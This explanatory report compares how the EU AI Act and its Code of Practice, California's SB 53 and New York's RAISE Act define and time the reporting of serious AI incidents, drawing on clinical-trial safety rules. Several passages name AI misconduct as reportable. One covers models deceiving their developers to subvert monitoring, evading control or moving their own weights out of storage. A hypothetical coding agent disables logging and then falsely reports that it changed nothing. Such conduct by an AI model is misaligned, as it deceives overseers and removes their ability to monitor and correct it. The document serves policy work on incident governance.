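# Defining a serious AI incident: criteria fixed in advance or expert review after the event

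## What a definition of a serious AI incident must settle

A serious AI incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough that someone must report it to an authority. The European Union and several US states now require the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to report such incidents, and lawmakers in each place have had to decide which events count.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "foundation models", which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and then power a variety of applications. The most capable are "frontier models". One model may answer tax questions in one product and medical questions in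 another, and the company that trained it may know little about either.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about certain events within a set time. The case for one starts with the risks that testing before release can miss. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, point out that many risks of AI models, including security holes and misuse, depend heavily on context and may appear only once people use the model. Healthcare and transport have the same problem, and have long run reporting systems to deal with it.

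The most urgent use of a report is as an early warning. If one product gives dangerous answers, other products running on the same model may be giving them too, and an authority can alert their makers. Reports also let investigators compare cases and find causes that no company could identify from its own records, and they provide evidence for holding a company to account. Some of these purposes call for different definitions, because a warning is most useful before anyone has established the cause, while a finding of fault has to wait until someone has. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ, starting with the policy goal.

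*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into four elements: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty, and the other half have only an incomplete one.

The definition of a serious incident determines which events must be reported. Authorities do not routinely read developers' logs, so they mostly learn of an event because the definition covers it or because a victim, a journalist or a court brings it to light. If the official record is blank, an authority cannot tell whether nothing happened or something happened that nobody had to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition also affects what companies monitor.

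### The parts of a definition

A common starting point is the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that could plausibly lead to such harm.

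Under the OECD definition, an AI incident is serious if someone dies or if the harm is itself serious. The definition gives little else to measure, because it repeats the word "serious" for each other kind of harm and adds only that disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible. Perset and Aranda call seriousness highly context-dependent and leave how to assess it for further discussion.

An invented case shows how much a definition still has to settle. A man with back pain asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot how much paracetamol he can take in a day. The chatbot, which runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained, gives him a figure twice the safe limit. He follows the advice for three days and spends two nights in hospital with liver damage before recovering fully.

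A definition must settle what kinds of event count. The chatbot kept running and produced a fluent wrong answer, which may or may not be a malfunction but is certainly a "use" in the OECD's sense. A definition can also leave out whole fields, such as military applications. It is harder to settle where one event stops. If the chatbot gave four hundred customers the same answer and nine of them fell ill, a regulator could count one incident, nine, or four hundred. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-level harms across a large population that have no moment at which they begin or end, such as psychological harm from conversations with chatbots.

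The kind of harm is easy to classify in the man's case, since liver damage is harm to health on any reading. If he had instead become depressed after months of talking to the chatbot, the OECD wording would still cover the harm, because it counts mental health as health, but a definition limited to bodily injury would not. Each category of harm also needs its own definition. Gomez and colleagues, who built and tested an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, found that nobody can score an undefined harm, so it cannot cross a threshold.

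A definition must also settle how severe the harm has to be. Two nights in hospital would clearly meet a threshold of "any hospital admission" and might meet one of "serious harm to health", but they fall far short of fifty people dead or seriously injured, the scale that California's law uses for catastrophic risk. Severity can also include more than the amount of harm. Perset and Aranda, drawing on more than thirty existing frameworks, also list who suffers the harm, how far it spreads, whether it is reversible and whether it recurs.

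People would argue about the causal link to the model. The man swallowed the tablets himself, and the leaflet in the box gave the right limit. The pharmacy chain had written instructions for the chatbot that may have pushed the model towards confident answers. Perhaps he had a liver condition that no one knew about. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is probably broad enough to cover the case despite these other factors, but a strict test of whether he would have fallen ill without the chatbot might not be. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, has a lower threshold. Sidhu and colleagues report that it accepts an *alleged* harm in which an AI system is "implicated". Gomez and colleagues attach a level of confidence to the causal finding.

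Suppose that a pharmacist had noticed how many packets the man was buying and stopped him. That would be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, not incidents. Wei and Heim include them, since they define incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". The model's error is the same whether or not the pharmacist steps in, which is a reason to want both cases reported. But a great many wrong answers could have hurt someone, and a duty to report them all would need some other limit.

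Somebody has to apply these tests, but no one party has all the facts. The hospital knows the diagnosis but has not seen the conversation, which the pharmacy chain holds. The developer may have a log with no name on it and no sign that anything went wrong. Any of the three could make the first judgement, or an authority or a panel could make it for them. Automatic monitoring is of limited help. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

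Last, the definition must settle when the reporting period starts. Suppose the man reads the answer on a Monday, enters hospital that Thursday and complains to the pharmacy chain a week later, and the chain takes another three weeks to tell the developer. If the law allows fifteen days from the injury, the deadline passes before the developer learns of the injury. If the period starts when the developer first learns of it, the fifteen days have just begun, and if it starts with a finding that the model caused the injury, they may not begin for months.

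### Fixed criteria, expert review and the clinical trial

Fixed criteria are conditions set before any event, which an outsider could check against facts such as a death, a hospital admission or a sum of money lost. Under expert review, a panel weighs the circumstances afterwards and decides whether the event was serious. Many approaches fall between these two. A rule can specify which outcomes count and leave causation to judgement, or list examples and let a panel add to them. It can also require companies to report everything above a low threshold and leave the grading of seriousness until later.

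Clinical trials have combined the two methods for decades. In a trial, a company (the sponsor) has doctors (the investigators) give a new drug to volunteers, and over the following months a great many things happen to those volunteers that may have nothing to do with the drug. The rules for sorting them come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. Its guideline E2A dates from 1994; the American edition is the FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), from the US Food and Drug Administration. An adverse event, under E2A, is any untoward medical occurrence in someone who has received the drug, whatever the cause. It is a *serious* adverse event if it has one of these outcomes:

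- death
- danger to life
- admission to hospital, or a longer stay for someone already there
- persistent or significant disability
- a birth defect

In medicine, "severe" describes an event's intensity and "serious" describes its consequences. A severe headache is medically minor, while even a mild heart attack is serious if it puts the patient in hospital. An event counts as a danger to life only if the patient was at risk of dying at the time, not if a worse version of it might have killed them.

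The list ends with an instruction that doctors use "medical and scientific judgment" about important events that match none of the five outcomes but endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Such events should usually count as serious. The FDA text gives convulsions without a hospital stay and drug dependency as examples. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2025) repeats this wording almost unchanged, as does the European Medicines Agency's current guideline for drugs already on sale, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025).

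A serious event must be reported quickly to the regulator only if it is also unexpected and there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The investigator tells the sponsor about serious events immediately and gives an opinion on the cause. If either of them reasonably suspects the drug, that is enough, so the event is reported even if they disagree. E2A sets no scale for how sure they must be. It mentions several scales that were in use, with grades such as "probably" and "possibly" related, and notes that no international standard existed.

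To decide whether a reaction is unexpected, the sponsor compares it with the Investigator's Brochure, the file of what researchers already know about the drug. A reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity does not fit that file, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. If the brochure lists hepatitis, a first case of fulminant hepatitis, a sudden and far more dangerous form, is still unexpected. This step requires judgement, but the sponsor judges the reaction against a text written before the event.

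Under E2A, the sponsor then has seven calendar days to report a fatal or life-threatening case and eight more to complete the report. The seven days start when the sponsor first knows that the case qualifies. For other serious, unexpected reactions, the sponsor has fifteen days. The first report can be incomplete, but it must include an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source, and an event that meets the tests.

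For drugs already on sale, the rules remove some of the judgement. When a patient or doctor reports a reaction unprompted, the rules treat the report itself as suspicion of the drug, and a company that cannot tell whether a reaction is expected must treat it as unexpected. The reporting period starts on "day zero", when anyone working for the company, including contractors, has enough information to see that the case meets the minimum criteria. The EMA text also covers near misses, meaning medication errors that never reached a patient, but companies report those only where local rules require it.

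By these standards, the man with the paracetamol suffers a serious event as soon as the ward admits him, with no judgment needed. If an emergency room had treated him and sent him home, a doctor would have had to judge whether the event was serious. Expectedness is harder to apply to AI. The closest equivalent to a brochure is the documentation a developer publishes with a model. If that already warns of wrong medical answers, a rule copied from drug trials would ordinarily keep his case out of the fast channel unless such cases were becoming markedly more common. A chatbot's developer also has no equivalent of a trial's list of participants or of the doctor responsible for each one.

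### Pre-registration and ethics boards

Fixed criteria are also called "pre-registered" criteria, a term from research. Researchers pre-register a study by publicly recording, before they collect any data, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed their measure of success after looking at the results. ICH calls for timely registration of trials in public databases, and sponsors must specify in the protocol, the trial's written plan, which data they will collect and how. Later changes need an ethics committee's approval first, unless they remove an immediate danger to participants or are purely administrative.

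Exceptions to safety reporting in clinical trials follow the same logic. When death is the outcome under study, the sponsor can agree with regulators beforehand that individual deaths will not go through rapid reporting, and the protocol records the agreement. Pre-registering a definition of a serious AI incident would mean publishing the conditions and then applying them to whatever happens. One difference is that a trial team knows which drug and disease it is studying, whereas people defining an AI incident have to cover products that do not exist yet.

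People who propose expert review often borrow the name "ethics board" as well. A research ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, protects the people who take part in studies. ICH recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one who is independent of the institution running the trial. Only members independent of the investigator and the sponsor should vote. Before the trial starts, the board reads the protocol, consent forms, recruitment advertisements and any plans to pay participants, then approves the trial, asks for changes or refuses. During the trial, the board reviews it at intervals that depend on the risk, receives reports of suspected, unexpected serious reactions, and can withdraw its approval.

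The list of outcomes settles most of the question of whether a particular event was serious, and the investigator and sponsor, not the board, settle the rest. The board also doesn't track the accumulating results for signs of harm. A sponsor may appoint a separate data monitoring committee to do that and to recommend whether the trial should continue, and some trials have an adjudication committee of specialists to classify outcomes. An "ethics board" that ruled on the seriousness of AI incidents would be closer to an adjudication committee than to a trial's ethics board, which does much of its work before anyone has taken the drug.

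## How the laws in force define a serious incident

The laws in the EU, California and New York set out the conditions for reporting an incident, and the developer is the first to apply them. None of the laws refers the question of seriousness to a review board. They are therefore closer to fixed criteria than to expert review, though many of the conditions depend on words such as "serious" and "materially", which careful lawyers could interpret differently.

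### The European Union's four harms

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. There must be an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and it must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
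- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or to the environment

The Act's definition is close to the OECD's but narrower in places. It omits harm to communities and the word "use", which clearly covered the paracetamol case. Under the Act, a fluent wrong answer has to be either a malfunction or an "incident", and as Sidhu and colleagues observe, the Act never defines "incident" on its own. In practice, whether an event qualifies probably has to depend mostly on the list of results.

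Three of the four results depend on the word "serious", but the Act gives no measure of seriousness. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry, which has to build reporting procedures around terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined. The rights clause has no severity test. Taken literally, a screening tool's rejection of one job applicant in breach of EU equality law counts as a serious incident, just as a death does. The infrastructure clause is stricter because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Engineers can usually restore a failed network, so a two-day power cut across a city might be serious but not irreversible, and would then be reportable only if it also caused one of the other harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the definition excludes many harms that are serious on any common-sense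 reading. A long but repairable power cut appears to be one of them.

The Act uses this definition in separate reporting duties for AI systems and for models. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems (which include certain safety components of regulated products) report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for any other serious incident. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the EU, and where appropriate to national authorities. Systemic risk here means large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual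 arithmetic steps).

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

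The definition of a serious incident does not fit well with the reporting duty for models. Article 3(49) concerns an AI *system*, which the Act describes as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions, while Article 55 concerns *models*. In the paracetamol case, the chatbot is the system, and the model inside it belongs to another company. One can sensibly read the two articles together to mean that a developer reports incidents in any system that contains its model. But the definition does not make that link, and it is less helpful where no product is on sale, for instance when someone copies a model from a company's server or a model misbehaves in an internal test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a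 platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers that sign it a more workable rule. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Commitment 9, on serious incidents, the test is whether the "involvement of their model" led to the harm, directly or indirectly, regardless of whose product the model was in. This test closes most of the gap between systems and models.

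The initial report has a different deadline for each type of harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or the model's own transfer of them out of secure storage. The weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.
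- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to mental or physical health, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only suspects the causal link "with reasonable likelihood", which is close to the standard in drug trials, where a reasonable possibility is enough. In the paracetamol case, the developer would have about fifteen days from the pharmacy chain's message, if that message gave it grounds to suspect its model. The Code also explicitly mentions mental health, while the Act uses only the word "health" and leaves open whether that includes mental health.

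The five-day category does not fit easily with the Act. Theft of weights is not one of the four harms, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. Read strictly, the Code requires a signatory to report a theft only if it leads to one of the four harms, though the loss might itself count as serious harm to property. The drafters presumably intended to cover more thefts than that, because they named them and set a separate deadline for reporting them. They also ask readers to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Still, a company that wanted to keep a theft quiet could cite the strict reading to argue that it need not report it.

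The first report can leave the explanation for later. It covers seven matters:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- what material shows the model's part in it
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can add a root-cause analysis later, along with any pattern that monitoring has found. If it lacks some of the information, it says so in the report. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolution.

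An incident counts as "resolved" once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company's own actions therefore end the incident, and the company is the first to judge whether they were adequate. It is hard to date the start of a standing condition, such as a slow worsening of mental health among many users, and harder to date its resolution. Under the Code, a company may give approximate dates, which helps a little. It may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the same reporting period. The pharmacy chain's nine sick customers might therefore lead to one report or several, depending on when they fell ill and what "similar" means.

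Under the Code, signatories also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report directly. They keep the documentation for at least five years. According to the recitals, the reason for starting early is that the relevant information is often dispersed and may have been overwritten by the time a company hears of an incident. The recitals also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

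The Code defines near misses but sets no deadline for reporting them. Data on near misses may appear in the analysis of a serious incident, and a company may have to reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that the model's risks are not acceptable. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the AI Office is likely to learn of a near miss first through an update to the company's safety documents, and only if the company has already concluded that its case for the model's safety has weakened materially.

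### The Commission's draft guidance and the 2026 amendment

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on serious AI incidents. The draft concerns Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems. According to DLA Piper, it aims to clarify the undefined terms, separate the duties of the different companies involved, and explain how the reporting duty interacts with other EU reporting rules.

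Model developers still have an interest in the definition in Article 3(49), because Article 55 relies on the same defined term. The AI Office would have trouble giving "serious harm" one meaning for a chatbot and another for the model inside it. Medicine already has a list of outcomes that could be used to define "serious harm" to health, under which any hospital admission is enough, but Article 3(49) includes no such list. "Indirectly" is harder to define than "serious harm". Without a limit, it would cover both the man's liver damage and a road accident on his way to hospital.

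Comments on the draft closed on 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it listed the guidance as still under preparation. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

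The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It simplifies the Act's implementation, partly because delays in writing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For incident reporting, it mainly changes who receives the report. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, as the CADE Project explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Providers of high-risk systems in that position must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The reporting periods and fines have not changed.

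A developer that sells a high-risk product built on its own model therefore deals with one authority. The pharmacy chain, which uses someone else's model, would still report to a national authority if its chatbot counted as high-risk. Before the amendment, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* criticised this split because reports reach different parts of the EU system and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The new rule reduces the problem for companies that make both the model and the product.

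### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, focuses on catastrophic harm. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Every frontier developer must report incidents, though some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

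Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

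A "critical safety incident" is then any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must occur outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

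The severity tests differ widely between categories. A cut hand is enough in the first and third, since the text requires bodily injury but not serious injury. The second seems to require more than 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage, though this is arguable. If a frontier model gave expert help with a nerve agent and the attack killed twelve people, a prosecutor could argue that the attack had risked hundreds of deaths, that this risk had materialised, and that the twelve deaths were the resulting harm. The developer would reply that a catastrophic risk materialises only when a catastrophe happens. Both readings are reasonable, and the definitions do not establish which is correct.

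The paracetamol case falls outside all four categories. Sixty deaths from the same chatbot's advice would very likely fall outside them too, even if a court treated the deaths as a single incident. Wrong dosage advice isn't help with a weapon, is unlikely to count as murder or assault, and doesn't involve a loss of control over the model. The definition also leaves out psychological harm, because the categories based on harm to individuals require bodily injury. In the EU, any one of those sixty deaths would be reportable. The California Legislature aimed the law at hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which its findings name as catastrophic risks, and the definition closely matches that aim.

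The first category also leaves a gap within that aim. Copying a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if the thieves do nothing visible with them. By the time someone gets hurt, the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) quotes a version of the clause that includes property damage, but the definition that governs reports covers only death or bodily injury, so a purely financial loss from stolen weights does not qualify.

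Only the fourth category applies before any harm occurs. The same paper argues that early reporting is justified when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. In its example, a model helps someone with a weapon, and the developer can read the conversation but cannot see what the person does next. A rule that requires confirmed harm would therefore depend on facts the developer will never have. California has accepted this reasoning only for deception.

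A developer has fifteen days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Later amendments are optional, whereas the EU Code requires updates every four weeks. Members of the public can also report incidents.

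In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether the reporting is objective, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish only an annual summary with anonymous, aggregated information, according to the codified text reproduced by the legal database CounselStack.

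### New York's version

New York has copied the definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the same four categories and definition of catastrophic risk. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) on the tracking site BillSponsor. The New York State Senate's page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois uses the term "critical safety incident" in its frontier model law, SB 315.

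New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to postpone the deadline by delaying its determination. The developer reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which must publish its own aggregated report every year from 2028. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

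On balance, the copying moved New York's law towards confirmed harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied safety incidents to "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. An account in the National Law Review, apparently of that earlier version, also lists several kinds of failure that were reportable with no mention of a victim, including the theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a frontier model. The final text lowers the casualty figure from 100 to just over 50, but access to weights now counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and failed controls have no category of their own.

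### Which words an outsider could check

Italics in the table mark wording that calls for judgement. An outsider with the right records could check most of the rest.

| | EU: models (Article 55 and the Code) | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Death; health; critical infrastructure; *fundamental-rights obligations*; property; environment. The Code adds *cybersecurity breaches* | The same six, without the Code's addition | Death; bodily injury; property damage or loss, but only through a *catastrophic risk* | As California |
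| **Severity test** | Any death; *serious* harm; *serious and irreversible* disruption; none for rights | As for models | Any bodily injury after misuse of weights or *loss of control*; otherwise more than 50 deaths or *serious* injuries, or over $1 billion | As California |
| **Causal link** | Model's involvement *directly or indirectly* led to the harm, or the company suspects so with *reasonable likelihood* | *Directly or indirectly* leads to the harm | *Results in*; *causing*; *materially contribute* | As California |
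| **Events before harm** | Rights infringements without injury; theft of weights, *arguably* | Rights infringements without injury | *Deceptive techniques* that show *materially increased* catastrophic risk | As California |
| **Deadline** | Act: *without undue delay*. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for *imminent* danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for *imminent* danger |
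| **Recipient** | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | National authority, or the AI Office if one company or group made both model and system | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger |

Most of the italicized words are in the row on causes. A death certificate can confirm a death, and accounts can confirm a billion dollars in damage, but whether a model "materially contributed" to either is harder to establish. Even California's plain "results in" is open to dispute whenever a person acted between the model and the injury. The EU wording is looser, which produces more reports and more disputes about how far the causal chain extends. The Code does at least specify how sure a company must be. California sets no comparable standard, and New York's "reasonable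 belief" standard applies to whether an incident has occurred, so it covers causation but doesn't address it separately.

Some of the terms in California's statute are hard to apply, even for the developer. The statute defines "property" and "model weight", but not "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" or "serious injury". If a coding agent switches off a logging tool because it slows down the agent's task, and then reports that it changed nothing, someone has to judge whether this is a critical safety incident. That means deciding whether the false report was a deceptive technique, whether it was meant to subvert monitoring, and whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Two safety researchers at the same company might well disagree. The category covering deceptive techniques, which is the only one that applies before harm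 occurs, is therefore the furthest from a fixed criterion.

### Twenty other places to look

The EU and the American states are unusual in having such texts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU but not the United States or China. It found 27 operative provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious incidents, and 78 "confirmed absences".

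A confirmed absence means that the researchers searched a jurisdiction's official sources, found no such provision in the instruments they mapped, and checked the result with an outside expert who knew of no further instrument. A rule could still exist elsewhere in that country's law. The 78 confirmed absences are spread across only twenty jurisdictions, so the ratio of 78 to 27 gives only a rough idea of how rare the duties are. The survey also used the OECD's definition of a serious incident as its test, which excludes any duty triggered only by near misses. The contents of the 27 provisions are more informative than these counts.

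Few of these provisions would bind a developer. Nine address the provider of a model or system, and only three of those, all EU law, are binding and in force. Elsewhere the duty usually falls on others, such as banks, online platforms or public bodies. Countries with many provisions on AI do not necessarily have many on incident reports. Across the four areas surveyed, Australia has 45 provisions and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on incident reports. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions and none on incident reports.

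Only six of the 27 provisions set a specific deadline. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, and a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts allows 72. The other three are the two EU duties on high-risk systems and the Code. Outside the EU and its member states, no instrument links a defined level of severity to a deadline.

Several countries route AI incidents through reporting channels they built for other problems, such as cyberattacks, data breaches or money laundering. This saves time, because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But the channels keep their original reporting triggers. If an AI system causes grave harm without a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, the company may not have to report it. Korea's guidelines for the financial sector come closest to covering events before harm. They ask firms to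 report immediately, without first assessing it themselves, if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred *or may occur*. The guidelines are voluntary, and no jurisdiction in the survey has a binding duty to report near misses.

Every duty in the survey also requires one organisation to report on what it controls. None requires anyone to combine reports from different developers or compare failures across models. If the same wrong dosage appeared in chatbots built on three companies' models, each company could assess its own cases correctly, but no authority in the sample would be responsible for combining them.

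## The case for criteria fixed in advance

Under current laws, a developer is the first to judge whether its own incident was "serious". Supporters of fixed criteria would remove most of that discretion by deciding, before a model goes on sale, which facts make an event reportable.

If the criteria were fixed in advance, the company would know its reporting duty beforehand and could build its monitoring around it. Outsiders who learned of an event could tell whether the company had to report it. An authority could compare counts from year to year, because the same facts would qualify each time. And a developer could not decide after an embarrassing event that it had not been serious. This last advantage is probably the largest, because developers hold most of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues found that for most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost entirely to developers,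 who also have the least institutional incentive to report them.

### Rules, standards and the number of decisions

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did.

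A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because the drafters have to decide in advance what should count. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what it requires or pay a lawyer for advice, and an adjudicator later has to decide how it applies to what they did. Lawmakers draft the law only once, but the work of using it recurs every time the question comes up, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often that happens.

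Suppose, for illustration, that a precise definition of a serious AI incident costs €500,000 to draft and a vague one costs €100,000. Checking an event against the precise definition takes €200 of staff time, while checking it against the vague one takes €5,000 of lawyers' and specialists' time. The precise definition then saves €4,800 per event and recovers its extra €400,000 drafting cost after 84 events.

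The choice between rules and a standard depends on how often the definition is applied, which is far more often than serious incidents occur. A company with hundreds of millions of users may have to apply it to thousands of complaints to find the few that qualify. This favours rules for familiar failures, such as wrong medical advice. For a kind of event that happens once in a decade, or has not happened yet, Kaplow's reasoning supports a standard, because the drafters of a rule would spend effort on detail that nobody uses.

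Kaplow also expects rules to have more effect on behaviour. People are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is, but what a standard requires is decided only after they have acted. A developer that knows hospital admissions are reportable can ask its business customers to tell it about them. If it knows only that "serious harm" is reportable, it has less idea what to ask for.

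Fixed criteria need not be crude, because drafters can add conditions. Kaplow treats the complexity of a law as separate from its timing, so the weakness of one simple threshold, such as California's figure of more than 50 casualties, does not count against fixed criteria in general. But Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, pointed out that some people will choose not to learn complex rules because learning them is expensive. A small developer, for example, may never read a list of forty conditions. The value of the extra detail depends partly on whether enforcement relies on self-reporting, as incident reporting does.

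### Incidents as broken safety claims

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, makes the case for fixed criteria from other dangerous industries. The proposal covers only threats to national security, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. Its models are the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, which describe reportable events in concrete terms and include events that hurt nobody:

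- Nuclear operators report any activation of a reactor's protection system or emergency core cooling. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut reported that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.
- Laboratories report, within 24 hours, any escape of a genetically engineered organism from containment, even a spill that made no one ill.
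- Aircraft operators report a fire in flight, a crew member too ill or injured to work, and engine debris that leaves a turbine anywhere except through the exhaust.

Someone on a night shift could apply these criteria without calling a specialist. Ortega contrasts them with the OECD's test for a hazard, which is whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. Suppose an AI company learns that someone is about to use its system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's network with traffic. If the company has no expert on cyberattacks or water systems on call, the staff on duty may not know whether serious harm is plausible, and they lose time finding out.

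An AI model has no containment building to inspect, so Ortega derives the criteria from the developer's own statements. Before release, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the system cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit a vulnerability. The evidence could be an experiment in which novices did no better with the system than without it.

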